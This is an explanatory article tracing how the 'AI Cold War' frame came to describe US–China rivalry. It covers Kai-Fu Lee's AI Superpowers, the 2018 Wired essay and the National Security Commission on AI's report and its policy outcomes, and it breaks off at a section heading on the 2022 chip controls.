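# How the "AI Cold War" Came to Describe US–China Rivalry

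## What the "AI Cold War" frame claims and where the phrase came from

The "AI Cold War" is a name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). It likens that rivalry to the Cold War, the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until about 1990. Journalists, officials and technology executives have used the name since 2018, and the comparison has spread into company lobbying and American law. Three texts stand out in its history: *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee; an October 2018 essay by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer in the magazine Wired; and the final report (March 2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. All three warn against a cold war or an arms race.

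The "AI Cold War" is a frame, a way of describing an issue that selects certain facts and suggests a cause and a remedy. A frame can mislead even if every fact in it is accurate, because its users can leave out other facts that matter.

### Race, arms race and cold war

The terms "AI race", "AI arms race" and "AI Cold War" imply quite different claims, but writers often treat them as interchangeable. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, found a large overlap between "AI arms race" and "AI Cold War".

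An AI race is a competition between countries or companies to be first or best in AI. The claim that such a race exists is broad and fairly weak, since it requires neither soldiers nor blocs. Gregory Allen's blog post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, made this kind of claim when it warned that the United States might lose the race for supremacy in AI research without new money and a strategic vision.

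An AI arms race exists when states build up military AI in response to one another, so two armies that buy similar software for unrelated reasons are not in one. The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepted the term in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) but expected many such races among many countries, because AI is general-purpose software and is more like electricity than a battleship. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, objected on similar grounds to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because AI is a collection of technologies and most of their uses are probably not military.

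The AI Cold War frame makes the most claims about US–China rivalry over AI. It holds that the rivalry resembles the US–Soviet conflict, with two hostile blocs, rival ideologies and separate technology systems. In Hertie School's *Is there an AI cold war?*, Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova describe the claim as one of binary competition between the two countries, and they doubt it. In this frame, third countries also have to pick a side. The policy that best fits the frame is decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' supply chains, research and markets.

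Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American ones. An observer who sees a race will ask how many months of lead the Americans have left, and will probably want more research funding and easier visas for engineers. An observer who sees an arms race will care less about test scores than about whether the Chinese military can use the model to pick targets or break into networks, and whether the Pentagon buys more AI in reply. That observer will want to match the Chinese effort or negotiate limits. An observer who sees a cold war will focus on the censorship rules the company must follow, the governments in Africa or the Gulf that may build on its model, and the American chips used to train it. Those concerns can easily lead to support for cutting off the chips and recruiting allies.

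Treating the model's release as a danger to the nation, rather than as a competitor's product, is an example of securitisation. International relations scholars use this term for presenting an issue as a national security threat that justifies exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the presentation, a government can do things that would normally meet resistance, such as banning a foreign product or overriding commercial interests. The term does not imply that the threat is invented. He and Heeks list serious reasons for treating AI as a security matter: the same software often serves civilian and military ends, it is harder to contain within borders than a missile, and armed forces are spending heavily on it. In their account, "cold war" goes beyond securitisation by adding military imagery and inviting comparison with one particular conflict.

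The Cold War was one of several analogies in use. A contributor to the roundtable *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?* noted that American analysts had also likened China's conduct in its nearby seas to the Monroe Doctrine, and north-east Asia to Europe in the early twentieth century. The Cold War offers more parallels, and a few of them recur in writing about AI. It set capitalist democracy against communist one-party rule. Two alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, faced each other across Europe, and each superpower courted the countries outside them. Both superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than they could have used. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and within a year the United States responded by founding NASA and voting federal money for science education. A "Sputnik moment" has since meant a rival's visible success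 that shocks a country into a national effort.

The "missile gap" belongs on the same list, though people who favour the comparison mention it less. In the late 1950s American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and they based policy on that belief. Satellite photographs helped to establish in 1961 that the United States was ahead.

### The events that supplied the material

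On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China's AI was to be in step with the advanced level worldwide by 2020, and some of its technologies and applications were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion), up from a target of 150 billion yuan for 2020. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for closer integration of civilian and military research. It also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

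Six weeks later, on 1 September, the Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". AP's *Putin* (2017) reported that he also considered it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. The first part of his remark was repeated more than the rest, and American articles about China regularly quoted it, although Putin was speaking about Russia and mankind in general.

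That November, Eric Schmidt gave Washington a blunter version of the Chinese plan at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and later chaired the NSCAI. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he called the strategy "pretty simple": by 2020 the Chinese would have caught up, by 2025 they would be better than the Americans, and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He was summarizing China's aims, but he went further than the plan, whose 2025 target covers only some technologies and applications.

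It was soon taken for a prediction, and the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents it as Schmidt's own. Schmidt's actual forecast, given in answer to a question at the conference, was milder. He expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries might "possibly" be level, and he found it hard to see how China could have overtaken the United States by then. Even people in the room seem to have heard something stronger. A State Department official told Schmidt that, by Schmidt's own account, China would be ahead by 2020.

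The same official asked about limits on technology to prevent an AI arms race. Schmidt answered that Chinese progress was a concern but not necessarily an arms race. Schmidt also doubted that the United States could keep the technology from others, because the mathematics was widely understood and AI has no counterpart to the fissile material that a bomb requires. Yet the speech drew its main lesson from the Cold War. Schmidt argued that Sputnik had led to NASA and that the 1950s had produced the interstate highways, and said, "This is that moment." (Congress had funded the highways in 1956, a year before Sputnik.) Schmidt did not mind whether the country acted from fear or from a wish to lead, as long as it invested.

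Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who was listening, recalled in Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) that he had pictured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging a shoe at the United Nations and threatening to bury the West. Work wanted a response from the highest levels of government, as after Sputnik, and suggested free education for AI students in return for joining a reserve corps. On whether Americans would make such an effort without a shock, he warned, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind."

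By the end of the month, Work had decided that the moment had arrived. Presenting a report on military AI spending to CNN (2017), he called China's July plan a "Sputnik moment" and asked for a national response led from the White House. The comparison was now much looser, since Sputnik was a machine in orbit that anyone with a radio could hear, while the plan was a statement of intentions in which China acknowledged how far it had to go. The CNN story, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017), uses the words "arms race" only in its headline and refers to an international "competition" in its text.

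Official policy was moving in the same direction. The US National Security Strategy of December 2017 named China a "strategic competitor", as He and Heeks recount. "Strategic competition" then became the standard term for China policy in both parties. According to RANE's *The Coming Tech War With China* (2018), the National Defense Strategy that Secretary of Defense James Mattis issued next made China's technological rise a centrepiece.

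In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that depended on American chips. ZTE nearly stopped operating until a settlement that summer. In July the United States put tariffs on $34 billion worth of Chinese goods, and China retaliated. In August President Trump signed legislation that tightened the screening of foreign investment and strengthened export controls, the government's limits on selling certain goods abroad. AI was a small part of these disputes, but anyone looking for evidence that the two countries' technology systems were separating could now cite government actions as well as speeches and plans.

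### Who used the phrase first

The phrase "AI cold war" is usually traced to Wired. He and Heeks attribute it to the headline of an essay by Thompson and Bremmer, which the magazine put online on 23 October 2018. That headline later changed. A blogger, pbokelly (2018), recorded the first version the next day in *The AI Cold War That Could Doom Us All*. By 19 December, when MIT Technology Review's *The US and China aren't in a "cold war"* (2018) objected to the comparison, the headline in circulation used the words "threatens us all". Wired's printed November issue ran the same essay as *Divided We Fail* (2018), a title that doesn't mention a cold war.

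Thompson and Bremmer wrote that by midsummer, talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was already "pervasive in the US media". Publications from earlier in 2018 support their account of the idea, though not of the exact wording.

The closest precedent came from Bremmer. On 2 January 2018 Eurasia Group, the political-risk consultancy he founded, published its annual list of dangers for investors and ranked a "global tech cold war" third. In *Risk 3*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) wrote that the United States and China were racing to master AI and supercomputing, and that the winner might dominate the coming decades. They expected countries in Africa, along with India, Brazil and even Europe, to have to decide whose products and standards to adopt. They also wrote that the shared internet was breaking up as governments put barriers around data and equipment. CBS News covered the item nationally,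 with Bremmer explaining that companies paid for AI in America and the state paid for it in China. *Risk 3* described the later frame's two hostile camps and separate technology systems nearly ten months before the Wired essay. It put much less emphasis on a contest of ideologies and focused mainly on how fragmentation would affect markets and security.

Other writers that year linked AI to the Cold War without yet presenting the complete frame. On 29 January, *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War* (Straub, 2018) came close to the exact phrase, but the opponents were the United States and Russia. In early February, RANE compared the "mad dash for AI" to the technology races of the Cold War, under a heading about a new space race. Wired itself ran an opinion piece about data protection on 28 March, *The Next Cold War Is Here, and It's All About Data* (2018). On 26 September,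 *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018), which opened Fortune's technology newsletter, described the whole structure of an AI Cold War without using the name, with two "AI superpowers" forcing smaller countries into "rival techno-blocs".

The Wired headline is therefore the earliest known dated use of the exact phrase for US–China rivalry. Someone may well have used it earlier, in print or at a conference, given what Thompson and Bremmer observed about the summer. The headline was a short label for an argument that one of the essay's two authors had been making since January.

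He and Heeks go back one step further, writing that the Wired essay traces the term to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and his May 2018 article in The Atlantic. They seem to be mistaken, since neither text supports the attribution. Thompson and Bremmer credit Kissinger with helping to draw the White House's attention to AI. "How the Enlightenment Ends", the Atlantic article, is about what becomes of human reason when machines reach conclusions that nobody can explain, not about a contest with China. In it, Kissinger calls for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. The attribution is tempting because few people had a larger part in the original Cold War or in the American opening to China.

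## What AI Superpowers and the Wired essay argued in 2018

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018, about a month before the Wired essay. Lee had led Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and Google's Chinese business before founding Sinovation Ventures, which invests in Chinese technology companies. He knew the industry well and had money in it. He predicted that China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States in developing and deploying AI.

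### Lee's case for China

Lee started from deep learning, a method in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from large amounts of data. He considered it the only true breakthrough in 60 years of AI research. He thought the remaining work was to apply it to bank loans, cameras and cars, much as engineers once spent decades finding uses for electricity. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, Lee (2018) wrote that AI had moved "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation". He argued that implementation needs many competent engineers and very few geniuses, so the American lead in elite researchers would count for less.

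He argues that AI has also moved from an age of expertise to an age of data. Once a company has enough computing power and capable engineers, the amount of data determines how accurate its algorithms are. China had more than 800 million internet users. According to Fortune's (2018) discussion of the book, they did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did and seemed more willing to give up privacy for convenience. In WeChat, the country's dominant app, users could book a doctor, file taxes and pay for groceries.

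Lee argues that four inputs decide success in this new age: data, entrepreneurs, AI scientists and government policy. He gives China the advantage in all but scientists, and thinks it has enough of those. His best material is about the entrepreneurs. Chinese founders copied American websites and then copied one another, in what he calls gladiatorial competition, and the survivors learned to "go heavy" by taking on the physical side of a business. The review site Dianping, for instance, built up food delivery with its own payment system and scooter riders. Its American counterpart Yelp relied mostly on restaurants' own arrangements and later retreated to reviews. Going heavy also produced more data. On policy, Lee accepts that the Chinese state wastes money on technology but thinks its speed and scale make up for it.

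In *AI Superpowers*, Lee scores the US and China in four "waves" of AI, as they stood in 2018 and as he expected them to stand five years later.

| Wave | Examples | 2018 (US–China) | Lee's forecast for 2023 (US–China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommended news, videos and products | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Loan decisions, analysis of medical records | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Face recognition, voice assistants | 40–60 | 20–80 |
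| Autonomous AI | Driverless cars, robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

The percentages are Lee's judgement as an investor and do not come from a formula. All four shift towards China. Lee does not average them, but on a simple average China's share rises from about a third to 55 per cent. The largest gain is in autonomous machines, the least developed of the four waves at the time.

Some of Lee's predictions have held up well. ByteDance, whose news app he admired, went on to reach users worldwide with TikTok, and the largest makers of surveillance cameras are Chinese. Business AI stayed mainly American. In a later talk reported by VentureBeat, Lee forecast that China would dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing, while the United States would keep its lead in business use and advanced research. Driverless taxis now operate in both countries, but they arrived much later than he predicted.

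The scorecard leaves out general-purpose language models, which are now at the centre of the rivalry. In 2018 Lee saw no known engineering path to abilities such as reasoning and common sense. China is now close behind the United States in these models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. Epoch AI, a research group, put the lag of downloadable models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The full gap is probably somewhat larger, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

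China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares individual sites rather than countries, but it shows a weakness in Lee's argument. He expected data to decide the contest once companies had enough computing power, but developers kept improving their models by using more chips, and China lacks advanced chips.

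Lee's prediction about the models therefore nearly came true, a few years later than he expected, but his reasons do not explain the outcome well. Language models learn largely from public text, much of it in English, so China's enormous stores of payment and shopping records probably did not help much.

### The reviewers' objections

In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review of the book published in Foreign Affairs in November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding praised Lee's chapters on Chinese companies and on jobs, but they thought the part on US–Chinese rivalry, which got most of the attention, was the weakest. They rejected the idea that deep learning came from a single breakthrough. Its concepts were decades old, a series of small and medium-sized innovations had made them useful, and more were still coming. They therefore expected laboratories that did fundamental research to keep finding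 things that product-minded entrepreneurs could not. They were right. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, more than a year before Lee declared in his book that the hard research was mostly done.

On data, they objected that a data set mostly helps to answer questions about that data set. Records of what Chinese readers click on will improve a Chinese news app, but it is hard to see how they would help the Chinese navy. Insiders at Tencent, WeChat's owner, also admitted that the company struggled to combine data from its own departments.

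The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, argued in *Review of AI Superpowers* that if the Chinese market is so peculiar that only local companies can succeed there, as Lee claims, then data from it should be nearly useless anywhere else. He also noted that Visa handled transactions on a scale similar to WeChat's payment service. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* pointed out that Google and Facebook each had more users worldwide than China had people.

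Zwetsloot and his co-authors were also less impressed than Lee by Chinese state funding. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof that the country could build strategic industries. The fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung spent on its chip business in 2017.

These objections are part of a wider criticism that American writers exaggerate Chinese strength as they once exaggerated Soviet missiles. For several years the data supported this criticism. The Hertie School paper by Bryson and Malikova found that in 2020, American companies with AI patents were worth more than six times as much as Chinese ones. He and Heeks cite a count of 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China in 2023, the year for which Lee had forecast rough parity.

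In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely available model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. Chinese models are now only months behind, so it is no longer an exaggeration to call China a close competitor in models. Critics still have a strong case that it is not one in chips.

The most lasting complaint from Zwetsloot and colleagues concerns the book's tone. In his final chapter, Lee warns against zero-sum thinking and compares the competition to the early export of steam engines and light bulbs. They called this "too little, too late" in a book titled *AI Superpowers*. *The Economist* had already summed up the book's thesis in the headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail."

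Lee continued to object, writing in 2019 that an AI arms race would be "a grave mistake". Bryson and Malikova nevertheless suggest that the phrase "AI cold war", or at least its wide use, may be due to him. There is no sign that Lee coined it, but the Wired essay that made it famous quotes both him and his book.

### AlphaGo and China's "Sputnik moment"

One passage Wired quoted calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent. It played two famous matches, which people often confuse when retelling the story.

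AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, and Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the result plunged China into an AI "fever". In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. China released its national AI plan two months later.

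The Ke Jie match probably did not trigger China's AI plan, although the plan came out two months later. A plan on that scale takes longer than that to write and approve, and the Chinese authorities would have been unlikely to block live coverage of the match if they had wanted to use it to rally the nation. Thompson and Bremmer report that science officials were already working on a plan when the Obama administration published its own AI reports in late 2016. The officials took those reports for the beginnings of an American strategy and decided to hurry.

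The Seoul match fits the Sputnik comparison better. A vast audience saw this foreign success, and it drew in money. Lee told Wired that the attention led him to start advertising his fund's AI investments. The match's effect on the government is harder to show. Beijing had named AI as a priority in 2015, and it issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon after the match for the plan to have begun as a response to it. AlphaGo seems to have sped up and popularised an effort that officials had already begun. Lee conceded in the book that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik.

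Chinese officials had reacted to American reports, and Robert Work then called the Chinese plan a Sputnik moment for the United States. Each side treated the other's documents as evidence that it was itself falling behind.

### The Wired essay

Thompson, then Wired's editor-in-chief, and Bremmer began their essay with the same two matches. They added a contest of political systems to the commercial and technical rivalry Lee described. They feared that AI would hinder the spread of democracy, because it lets a government watch its citizens closely and at low cost. Many people in the West had assumed that digital technology would help democracy spread.

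The Wired essay argued that China had two advantages that authoritarian states have over democracies. One was data, which Chinese companies collected in huge quantities under weak privacy rules and which the state could easily obtain. The other was those companies' close ties to the government. Beijing had named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to a national AI team, while Google was pulling out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, after its employees protested.

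The Wired essay's argument about data is the same as Lee's and has the same weaknesses, though Thompson and Bremmer noted that some kinds of AI can generate their own data if they have enough computing power. The essay's argument about companies has held up less well. From late 2020 Beijing spent about two years disciplining its technology giants, which greatly reduced their market value. Meanwhile the large American companies became important defence contractors, as He and Heeks point out.

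The Wired essay warned of a split into two technology blocs that could not work together, like the closed economic blocs of the Cold War. It did not expect the United States to benefit, and argued that a "permanent cleavage" would "only give techno-authoritarianism more room to grow". He and Heeks summarise its advice as dropping the cold war rhetoric and working with China on concrete rules and standards for AI.

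The essay's headline presents the Cold War parallel as a fact, but Thompson and Bremmer meant it as a warning. The subtitle calls an arms race a huge mistake, and the two writers stress that the Cold War was not inevitable in 1945 and grew out of choices that governments made over the next five years. Thompson had already written a history of the Cold War, *The Hawk and the Dove* (2009), told through two American strategists, Paul Nitze and George Kennan.

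### The imagined world of 2022

To show where the split might lead, Thompson and Bremmer described how the world could look in 2022, a scenario that can now be checked against what happened.

The Wired essay predicted that the trade conflict would continue and that China would refuse to yield. This was broadly right, since a partial deal in January 2020 left most of the tariffs in place and President Biden kept them. The essay also predicted that the United States and its key allies would shut the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of their networks, which mostly happened. Australia had done so before the essay appeared, Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2020, and Canada banned both companies in 2022. Germany had not acted by 2022.

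They were wrong about chips. They imagined that by 2022 China would have reduced its reliance on American semiconductors through investment and theft. In fact, China was still so reliant that year that Washington could exploit the dependence with export controls. China has since replaced some American chips with its own, but not all. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's chips now handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

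The Wired essay also pictured American and Chinese academics locking their best AI research in government safes. Collaboration between the two countries suffered, and many Chinese-American scientists grew afraid under the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that critics accused of racial profiling. But scholars in both countries kept publishing. Most of the new secrecy was commercial. OpenAI, for example, withheld nearly all technical details of its GPT-4 model in 2023. Chinese companies became the leading publishers of models that anyone can download, nearly the opposite of what the essay foresaw.

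The forecast that the two powers would fail to agree on common standards was half right. They share a single 5G standard, to which Huawei contributed heavily. They had agreed on little about AI by 2022 and have not agreed on much since. In 2024 each country supported a non-binding United Nations resolution on AI that the other had sponsored.

The last item matters most for the AI Cold War frame. Thompson and Bremmer correctly expected France and Russia to try to build their own AI industries and lag far behind. They thought other countries would then have to commit to American or Chinese technology, in a way "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War". Few governments have made such a clear choice. According to research cited by He and Heeks, Southeast Asian governments hedged to varying degrees when deciding whether to let Huawei build their 5G networks.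 ASEAN, the region's main organisation, seeks cooperation on AI with both powers, and South Korea, an American ally, is promoting "sovereign AI" to countries wary of both.

Thompson and Bremmer were generally good at predicting what Washington and its closest allies would do, but much worse at predicting how everyone else would respond.

### Webster's objection

Graham Webster, an editor of the DigiChina project at the think tank New America, rejected the comparison in MIT Technology Review that December. He argued that American and Soviet science had developed largely separately, while the United States and China shared one technological system. He pointed to ZTE, which depended on American chips, and Apple, which relied on Chinese components and assembly and earned a fifth of its revenue in China. Webster also thought the phrase was harmful because it implied a struggle for survival between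 two blocs, led policymakers back to strategies from the 1950s and made people on each side more hostile to the other. He suspected that writers used it as a placeholder for a situation that was hard to describe.

Decoupling has weakened the factual part of this objection. Webster cited ZTE as evidence that the two countries were closely tied, but both governments concluded from such cases that they should depend less on a rival that could shut down their companies. The two countries are now much less integrated in advanced chips, telecommunications equipment and investment than they were when he wrote.

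The US and Chinese economies are still far more connected than the American and Soviet economies, which hardly traded with each other. US–China trade in goods reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the year of Wired's scenario, and remains very large despite falling since. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, American carmakers were short of parts within weeks. The Soviet Union never had that kind of leverage over American industry. Decoupling leaves Webster's point about harm intact and, if anything, makes it more pressing, since officials who expect two blocs have more reason to build them.

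Bremmer's later remarks show that the question is unsettled. GZERO Media's *The next great game* summarises a speech in which he doubted that the United States and China were in a new cold war, because both would be too busy with problems at home. He was gloomier by the Munich Security Conference of February 2026. In a clip recorded there, GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*, he described "literally zero trust" between the two countries over AI.

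## How the National Security Commission on AI carried the frame into US policy

Congress ordered its own study of the rivalry before Lee's book or the Wired essay came out. In March 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create a national security commission on AI. Congress included the commission in the defence bill that Trump signed that August, which also strengthened export controls. Lee, Thompson and Bremmer therefore had no part in creating the NSCAI, though they could still influence its members.

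The law let the Pentagon choose two of the commission's fifteen members and the Commerce Department one, as Inside Defense reported, and left the other twelve to congressional leaders. The members elected Eric Schmidt as chair and Robert Work as vice chair, who had both compared the moment to Sputnik in 2017. None of the fifteen had made a career of studying China. Of the other thirteen, four came from large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs start-ups useful to the CIA, and Gilman Louie had run it before him. Kenneth Ford, William Mark and Steve Chien were computer scientists, and José-Marie Griffiths was a university president. Mignon Clyburn, Katharina McFarland and Jason Matheny had held senior government posts in communications, Pentagon purchasing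 and intelligence research.

While he chaired the commission, Schmidt also wrote about China with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Their Belfer Center paper, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, is the clearest link between Lee's book and the commission. Allison and Schmidt recommend the book and repeat its case that an era of implementation favours China. They also repeat the AlphaGo story, dating the match against Lee Sedol to 2016 in one passage and 2017 in another. The paper quotes Schmidt's view that, with data tools like Amazon's, the Soviet Union "might well have won the Cold War". It also warns of an unconstrained arms race, while calling AI a race that the United States "can and must win".

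### From diagnosis to remedy

The commission published its final report, about 750 pages long, on 1 March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They considered China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The *Final Report Executive Summary* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change.

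Schmidt and Work mainly recommended spending more money. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a "modest down payment". One target was to double non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They wanted about $35 billion more for chip plants, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. They aimed to keep the US at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. For readers who disliked deficits, they again cited the interstate highways, to which President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, had committed $10 billion.

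The commissioners also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific aims. Schmidt and Work likened it to the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 as the Cold War began. The commissioners called for a second National Defense Education Act as well; the first was passed in 1958, after Sputnik. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed companion to the report, credited the first act with helping America to win the space race. It proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts, at a cost of $7.2 billion over five years.

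The words "Cold War" do not appear in the executive summary or in the letter from Schmidt and Work. The commissioners begin the summary by saying that no "comfortable historical reference" fits AI and that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". But a few paragraphs later they write that AI is expanding America's "window of vulnerability", a phrase made famous around 1980 by Paul Nitze, one of the two strategists in Thompson's history of the Cold War, and other hawks. They used it to describe their fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles, which a presidential commission largely dismissed in 1983. The commissioners rejected the Cold War as a description of the rivalry but still borrowed its vocabulary and its institutions.

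The commission also wanted limits on the rivalry. Its chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, warned that cutting the two countries' ties could hurt Americans, and said that links between researchers were often good for both sides. It proposed "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors instead of a full break, and a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on AI, biotechnology and other technologies. The commission wanted Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. It also proposed green cards for nearly all foreigners who earned a science or engineering doctorate in the United States and had a job offer, including Chinese students, 85 to 90 per cent of whom already stayed after a doctorate.

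Schmidt made the same point at the launch. "We don't have to have a cold war. We do need to be competitive," he told Axios, which headlined its story *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*. Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, gave equal weight to the limits on that competition, reporting that the commission wanted to compete with China head-on but not to decouple completely.

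### The critics

Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, was not persuaded by these assurances. In *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race with China*, published in The Nation, he argued that the commissioners used Cold War language throughout to win support, beginning with a new weapons "gap" in which China replaced the Soviet Union. He quoted a passage likening AI to the missiles that had once brought threats "closer to home". He thought the plan would turn universities into outposts of the Pentagon, and that stricter visa checks would lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars. He also found it ironic that a plan to beat China would make America more like China by harnessing private companies to the military.

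Klare was right about the language, as the education act and the "window of vulnerability" show. His forecast for the universities was too pessimistic, though he acknowledged that the commissioners opposed ending all scientific ties. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* also found "a distinct Cold War character" in a draft of the report, but Klare is a fellow of the association, so this was hardly independent support. Praise for the report was not fully independent either. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed it on the day of its release, and Work had once led CNAS.

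Other critics looked at who stood to gain. Schmidt sat on Alphabet's board until 2019 and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Several commissioners' companies competed for Pentagon work such as JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract, while the commission was urging the Pentagon to work more closely with the technology industry. A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC in 2022 that he had complied with all the rules. In their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said the commission had operated transparently. It was transparent partly because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the commission had to open its meetings.

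The conflict of interest was real but does not fully explain the report. Large technology companies also did business in China, which gave them a reason to favour narrow controls and continued trade. Their interests may therefore account for some of the report's restraint as well as its requests for money.

### What became policy

The commission set out to make its ideas easy to enact. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included draft legislation, a year before the final report. After the final report came out, the commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that the commissioners would spend six months getting proposals into the next defence bill. Congress had already adopted several in the defence law of January 2021, including a steering committee on new technology for senior Pentagon and intelligence officials. The evidence of influence is strongest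 here, because the commission made a specific written proposal, Congress enacted something very close to it, and the commissioners publicly thanked Congress for doing so.

One widely repeated figure exaggerates this success. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item summarising Wired's article, said the commission's recommendations appeared in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. Congress passed fewer than a hundred laws in total that year, so the figure may be a count of individual provisions or recommendations.

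The larger proposals had mixed success. McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics that advocates of a new education act were still preparing a proposal for the next administration.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Congress never came close |
| About $35 billion for chip plants | Congress provided $39 billion in 2022 |
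| Technology Competitiveness Council | Neither Biden nor Trump created it |
| Second National Defense Education Act | Still only a proposal in late 2024 |
| Joint limits on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands | US rules in 2022, Japanese and Dutch rules in 2023 |
| Regular US–China dialogue on technology | A first round of official AI talks in May 2024 |

Some of the commission's people went into government. Matheny became a senior White House adviser on technology and national security in March 2021, within weeks of the report. Chris McGuire, a former commission staffer, later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. Both could bring the commission's ideas into the White House, but their appointments do not prove that officials acted on the report. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project,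 which Bajraktari ran. They modelled it on a project that Henry Kissinger had directed in the 1950s.

The $39 billion for chip plants came from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The funding resembles the commission's proposal in size and purpose, but members of both parties had introduced the original CHIPS bill in June 2020. Congress authorised the programme, without funding it, two months before the commission's final report. The commission was among the first of many advocates, having called for American leadership in AI hardware as early as March 2020. Chipmakers also pushed Congress to act, as did a chip shortage that stopped car factories in 2021. The commission probably helped, but the act would very likely have passed without it.

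### The chip controls of October 2022

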